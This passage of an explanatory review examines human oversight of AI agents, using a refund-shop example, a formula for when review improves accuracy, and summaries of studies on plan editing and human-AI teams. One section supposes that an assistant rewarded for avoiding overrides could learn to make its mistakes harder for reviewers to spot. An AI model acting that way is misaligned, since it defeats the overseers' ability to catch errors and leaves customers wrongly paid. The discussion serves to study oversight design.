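A payment that nobody overrides may be right, or the reviewer may not have looked at it properly. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 14% of the errors, as in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. The record will contain seven corrections and 43 approvals of wrong amounts. If the shop treats approval as proof that a refund was right, the assistant's error rate will appear to be 0.7% instead of 5%, and the training data will contain about six approved mistakes for every correction.

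The study by Zavattari and colleagues contains a small demonstration of this problem. To measure how much work supervision takes, they simulated an overseer who checked fewer cases as its trust in the model grew, down to 5%. In one run with the altered Qwen model, this overseer recorded no interventions, although the model had failed 17 times. The researchers knew about the failures only because they also checked the cases the overseer had skipped.

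HG-DAgger trains only on what the person does during a takeover, so it does not treat silence as approval. But it learns nothing from a danger that the person misses. Kelly and colleagues warn that it is unsuitable where an expert cannot quickly recognize and respond to unsafe situations. The missed errors are also unlikely to be a random sample. A refund of $7,000 would attract attention, while a refund of $70 on a $70 order looks normal, so the assistant would mostly learn to avoid mistakes that staff already catch.

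Training only on deferrals has a similar gap. HILA's second loop saves an expert's solution only when the model asks for one, so it saves nothing when the model is confident but wrong. During training, the first loop helped correct this by using an answer key to reward deferral where the model would otherwise fail, but a shop processing live refunds has no answer key.

An override also doesn't necessarily show what caused the problem. Zavattari and colleagues had planned to study models that asked a second question after the user had answered the first, which happened in 45–67% of cases. In the two models they retested, the behaviour disappeared when the software included the model's own first question in its state. Before that change, the models had no record of having already asked. The fault was in the software, so training the models on corrections would have been the wrong fix.

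The person may also have information the system lacks. Suppose an employee refunds the full $70 because the customer explained on the phone that both lamps were broken. The record will show an apparent correction, even though the assistant read the written message correctly. Training on that record would teach the assistant to overpay. If the employee adds a short note giving the reason, the shop can add the missing fact to the state or leave the case out of the training data.

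A more serious danger arises if the shop rewards the assistant for avoiding overrides. The number of overrides can fall because the assistant makes fewer mistakes or because the reviewer catches fewer of them.

| Assistant | Wrong payments in 1,000 | Catch rate | Overrides | Wrong payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Makes fewer mistakes | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| Makes its mistakes harder to spot | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |

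Both changes halve the number of overrides, so a reward based only on overrides would score them equally. This argument rests on how the reward works and is similar to Mitchell and colleagues' warning about plans that are easy to skim. None of the experiments above trained a model on real people's approvals to see whether it learned to hide mistakes. The gemma result shows a simpler version of the problem, because a model that never asks is never corrected for asking too much.

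The shop can detect the difference by rechecking a random sample of the payments that staff approved. In the earlier case with 43 undetected errors, a careful check of 200 approvals would find about nine. Those nine would also be useful training examples, since they are absent from the ordinary override record.

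## Whether people and AI do better together

Pausing the AI so a person can intervene is worthwhile only if the final results improve. To test this, a researcher has to run the same tasks with the AI alone, with the person alone, and with both. Comparing the joint results with the person's shows whether the person needed the AI at all, and comparing them with the AI's can reveal cases in which the person made the AI's work worse.

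### How the same reviewer can help one system and harm another

In a simple case, three numbers are enough to predict how accurate the pair will be. Let a be the share of steps that the AI gets right alone, d the reviewer's catch rate and f the wrongful override rate. The reviewer checks every step and replaces each error they catch with the right step. The steps that end up right are then the right proposals that the reviewer leaves alone, a(1−f), plus the wrong proposals that the reviewer corrects, (1−a)d:

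**Accuracy with review = a(1−f) + (1−a)d**

The table applies this to a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right steps.

| Per 100 steps | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review | 85 | 95 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 6 | 2 |
| Right steps the reviewer spoils | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Right with review | 86.75 | 92.25 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the stronger AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct steps to spoil. Review raises accuracy only when it fixes more steps than it spoils, or (1−a)d > af, so a must be below d/(d+f). For this reviewer the threshold is about 89%. With the 14% catch rate from Anthropic's approval study and the same 5% rate of spoiling correct steps, it would be about 74%.

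Small differences in accuracy at each step add up over a long run. If errors at different steps are independent, the weaker AI completes ten steps without a mistake in 20% of runs on its own and 24% with review. Review lowers the stronger AI's rate from 60% to 45%.

This is the earlier cost rule, assuming that reviews are free and both kinds of mistake cause equal losses. If a missed error causes a much larger loss than a spoiled step, review can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. The two rates may also change as the AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower d, but a reviewer who trusts the system may change fewer right steps, which would lower f. Reducing f from 5% to 1% would raise the threshold from 89% to 98%.

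Reviewing fewer steps also avoids the damage. Suppose the stronger AI pauses for review at only ten of its 100 steps, and three of those ten are wrong. On average, the reviewer corrects 1.2 errors and spoils 0.35 right steps, so accuracy rises to 95.85%, compared with a fall to 92.25% when all 100 steps are reviewed.

### An experiment with plans and actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested human involvement at two points, before the work began and at each action. The analysis covered 248 people recruited online, who each did six everyday tasks with an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model much weaker than those available in 2026, and worked in a simulation, so no real money moved.

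The assistant first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as buying currency. The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could control the actions, which made four groups. Participants who edited plans could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who controlled the actions saw each one before it ran and had three choices:

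- **Proceed:** let the action run.
- **Give feedback:** write a comment, after which the assistant proposes an action again.
- **Specify an action:** choose another action from a list and fill in its details.

These match the approval, comment and override in the refund example. After an action ran, participants could also comment on the result and have the assistant try again. Participants earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

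| | Assistant alone | Person controls actions | Person edits plan | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Plan quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the execution | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

On average, people who did both got correct results two percentage points more often than the assistant alone, while those who only edited the plan did so seven points less often. These differences were not significant.

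Trust is calibrated when a person trusts something that is right or distrusts something that is wrong. Three of the six original plans were perfect, so anyone who trusted every plan would have had calibrated trust in 50% of them, almost exactly the average in each group. Participants in the group that could not change anything could hardly tell perfect plans from flawed ones, trusting about 87% of the perfect plans and 86% of the flawed ones. One participant who could edit the plans wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

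Taking part also made people less confident. Compared with the group that watched the assistant work alone, both groups that edited plans had less confidence in the planning, and both groups that controlled actions had less confidence in the execution. Their trust was no better calibrated, though the lower confidence might have been useful if they had doubted the flawed plans in particular.

In participants' workload ratings, editing plans significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while controlling actions affected effort and how well people thought they had done. The group that did both therefore took on both kinds of extra work.

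### Where people repaired the work and where they damaged it

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows the share of correct results.

| Task | Original plan | Assistant alone | Controls actions | Edits plan | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
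| Set weekday alarms | Perfect | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Perfect | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Perfect | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

In the currency task, the plan put both trades into one main step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. People who edited the plan could split the step in two, though few got the task right. People who only controlled actions had no way to add the missing trade, and none of them got the task right.

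In the travel task, the plan was sound, but the assistant usually selected an itinerary that did not match the request. When people controlled the actions, they could replace that itinerary, and significantly more of them got the right result, though more than three quarters of the trips were still wrong.

In the alarm task, participants made a good plan worse, much as a refund reviewer might change a correct $30 to $70. The original plan scored 5 out of 5, but average quality fell to 4.3 among people who only edited the plan and 4.8 among those who did both. The share of correct results fell from 95% for the assistant alone to 75% and 82%, respectively.

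The results were mixed even though people were willing to intervene. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Those who controlled actions specified their own actions 445 times and gave feedback 254 times. However, people often did not intervene where the assistant needed it.

The results for the group that did both roughly fit the earlier formula if each task counts as one step. Judging by their gains on the currency and travel tasks, where the assistant almost always failed, and their losses on the alarms and flights, people appear to have corrected about 15% of its errors and spoiled about 11% of its correct results. Those rates put the threshold at 58%, so people should have improved the results on the television repair, where the assistant alone scored 44%, and harmed them on the credit card bill, where it scored 78%. Both results changed in the predicted direction,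 but neither change was significant and the tasks were very different, so this is only a rough check.

Of the 717 cases with plans of the highest quality, 235 still ended in a wrong result. Nearly half of those failures involved a wrong detail in an action, and in nearly half the assistant could not produce a valid action. Approving a plan is therefore a poor substitute for checking important actions.

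He, Demartini and Gadiraju also compared the groups after removing cases where a participant had made the plan worse. The group that did both then scored 58%, still not significantly above the assistant's 54%. This comparison favours human involvement because it removes people's harmful edits and keeps their helpful ones. The researchers had also excluded four participants who produced more than three low-quality plans each, which could make involvement look slightly better than it was.

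The experiment had no group that did the tasks without the assistant, so it cannot show that people and the assistant do better together than either does alone. People who can already set an alarm on their phone may not need help from an assistant that does it correctly 95% of the time.

### What happens across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured how the person did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together.

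The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. A positive value in the table means the pair did better.

| The pair compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
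|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The pair did best when the person was better at the task than the AI. In creation tasks, where people produced open-ended work such as text or images, the average gain could have been due to chance, but it was significantly better than the average loss in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options.

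Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why the person's ability matters so much. The AI was 73% accurate both at classifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In 100 bird pictures, the AI would make 27 errors, so people must have corrected at least 17 of them to reach 90% accuracy. With the hotel reviews, people's changes introduced more errors than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, the refund shop should choose reviewers who are good at calculating refunds, rather than whoever is available.

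Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, but the studies varied enormously, so some designs may have helped and others may have hurt.

These scores do not reflect every reason to keep a person involved. The law may require a human decision, or a company may need someone to prevent a rare but serious harm. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where working together might be most valuable.

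### A later analysis of generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict, so the findings might not apply to language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore examined experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in a collection that barely overlapped with their earlier one.

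Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison could use only the 54 of 451 experiments that measured the AI alone. Removing eight unusual experiments reduced the loss in that comparison to g = −0.20.

Pairs tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were also associated with a larger improvement over the person alone, unlike in the 2024 analysis. The researchers treat both findings as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

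AI agents did nearly all the work on this analysis, from finding papers to extracting the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each main stage and had a model from another company do the same. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong figures in its sample. These checks are too small to rule out errors across hundreds of papers. The same three researchers wrote both analyses, so the second does not independently confirm the first, even though it draws on different experiments.

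### From one piece of advice to a series of steps

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, much as with an approval prompt. Choosing an action from a menu also fits Vaccaro and colleagues' definition of a decision task, the type of task in which combining people and AI led to losses on average. Their results therefore give good reason to doubt that having a person approve every step will improve an AI that is already better than its reviewer.

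Advice experiments are weaker evidence about a whole run of steps. Correcting one answer in such an experiment usually improves only that answer, whereas correcting an early step in a run, such as the refund calculation, can also prevent later mistakes. A wrong override can also cause later mistakes, so intervening during a run could bring larger gains and larger losses than giving a final verdict.

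Step-by-step work also offers more ways to divide the job. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each judged the whole case. A shop could instead have the assistant find the order and the policy while an employee decides the amount. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from statistically significant. The 2026 result is more encouraging, but it does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

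Writing a replacement step is closer to creating something than to choosing between options. The advice experiments provide less evidence about this kind of intervention, or about the fatigue of answering one prompt after another. Measuring these effects requires people to work through complete tasks with an agent.

### Planning for several agents

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 13 people at an industrial research lab corrected plans for a group of AI agents. Each plan appeared as a diagram of connected subtasks, each assigned to an agent for code, mathematics, web searches or common sense. The agents worked on questions such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average and how far apart two basketball players were born.

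Each person worked on four questions with a basic interface and four with a fuller one. In both, they could comment on the whole plan, edit it by hand and run it. The fuller interface also let them comment on a selected part, and merge or split subtasks by hand or with the AI's help.

| | Basic interface | Fuller interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan completeness, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
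| Average time per task | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Average number of editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of direct editing, from 1 to 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The extra options made direct editing feel easier, but people made more edits and did not get better answers. They got 33 of 52 answers right with the extra options and 37 of 52 without them, a difference too small to show that the options lowered accuracy. As with Hippo, people's impressions were more favourable than the evidence about results.

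In sessions lasting 70 to 171 minutes, participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, then less often in the second half as they tired and hurried to finish. By the end, they often accepted answers that merely looked plausible, so a short test of a new interface could overestimate how well people will use it in long sessions.

He, Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation in which software added errors to good plans and supplied instructions for repairing them. On mathematics problems, 84.0% of the plans led to the right answer when the model rewrote the whole plan, compared with 54.5% when it rewrote only the selected part. Real participants were wary of rewriting the whole plan, which one compared to "rolling a dice". The simulation suggests that they may have been too cautious, but its instructions always specified the right repair. A person has to find the fault first, and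 their comment may make the model rewrite parts that were fine.

The study did not measure the person or the AI working alone, so it cannot show whether the two do better together than either does alone. It does give evidence of how quickly the need for review can change. The researchers had three models write plans for the same 200 questions and counted the faulty ones. The last column below applies the earlier formula, with a reviewer who corrects 40% of faulty plans and spoils 5% of good ones.

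| Model | Faulty or unreadable plans | Good plans without review | Good plans with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67 | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 97.5% | 93.6% |

No one measured those review rates on these plans, and a real reviewer might leave more of GPT-5-mini's good plans unchanged. Still, if a company tested plan review with GPT-3.5 Turbo and kept the same procedure after changing models, a large gain could become a loss, even with the same staff.

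### Magentic-UI and simulated users

One reason for people and agents to work together is that people know things an agent does not. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop and knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one. An agent might sensibly plan to search Amazon. The user can correct the plan in a few seconds, while the agent could otherwise spend minutes or hours on the wrong approach.

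Magentic-UI, the web agent described earlier, lets people edit this plan before work starts. They can later take over the browser, for instance to solve a CAPTCHA, and then hand control back. The agent can also ask for help, but its instructions allow this only for clarification or after the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues based these instructions on informal testing because they had no clear measure of when to interrupt someone.

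The researchers tested the interactive features with simulated users on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, and with real people in qualitative studies. Simulated users make it easy to try many rules for asking for help, and the researchers suggest using them this way. But a rule that works well in simulation may be wrong for an office, because interruptions do not take a simulated user away from other work. Simulated users also cannot show whether an ordinary person would notice a mistake, and the same is true of the simulated corrections in the tests of in-place feedback.

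Mozannar and colleagues expect one of the main benefits to come from running several tasks at once, since even an agent that is worse than a person can make partial progress on many tasks for the person to finish. They recognize that the main limit is people's ability to supervise all these agents. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, real users of Magentic-UI had to manage three tasks at once. Divided attention may have contributed to their many wrong answers on the aquarium task, but the study cannot show how much because no group did one task at a time.

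### Time and effort

Working with an AI can make a person less accurate and still be worthwhile if it saves enough time. Suppose an employee working alone spends five minutes on each refund and gets 92 of 100 right. If the employee instead reviews an AI assistant's proposals, each refund takes one minute and 88 are right. Review saves 400 minutes but leads to four more wrong refunds. It is worthwhile if each wrong refund costs the shop less than it pays for 100 minutes of staff time. The shop could also spend some of the saved time rechecking its largest payments.

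The experiments give much less information about time than about accuracy. He, Demartini and Gadiraju planned for 30-minute sessions, but paid people who both edited plans and controlled actions for another ten minutes because they took longer. That is about 100 extra seconds for each of the six tasks. If the two-point improvement over the assistant alone was real, each additional correct result took roughly 80 minutes of extra human time. That might be worthwhile for a large bank transfer but not for setting an alarm.

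In the multi-agent study, people spent just over eight minutes on each question with either interface. The study had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine and a calculator, so there is no way to tell whether the agents saved any time.
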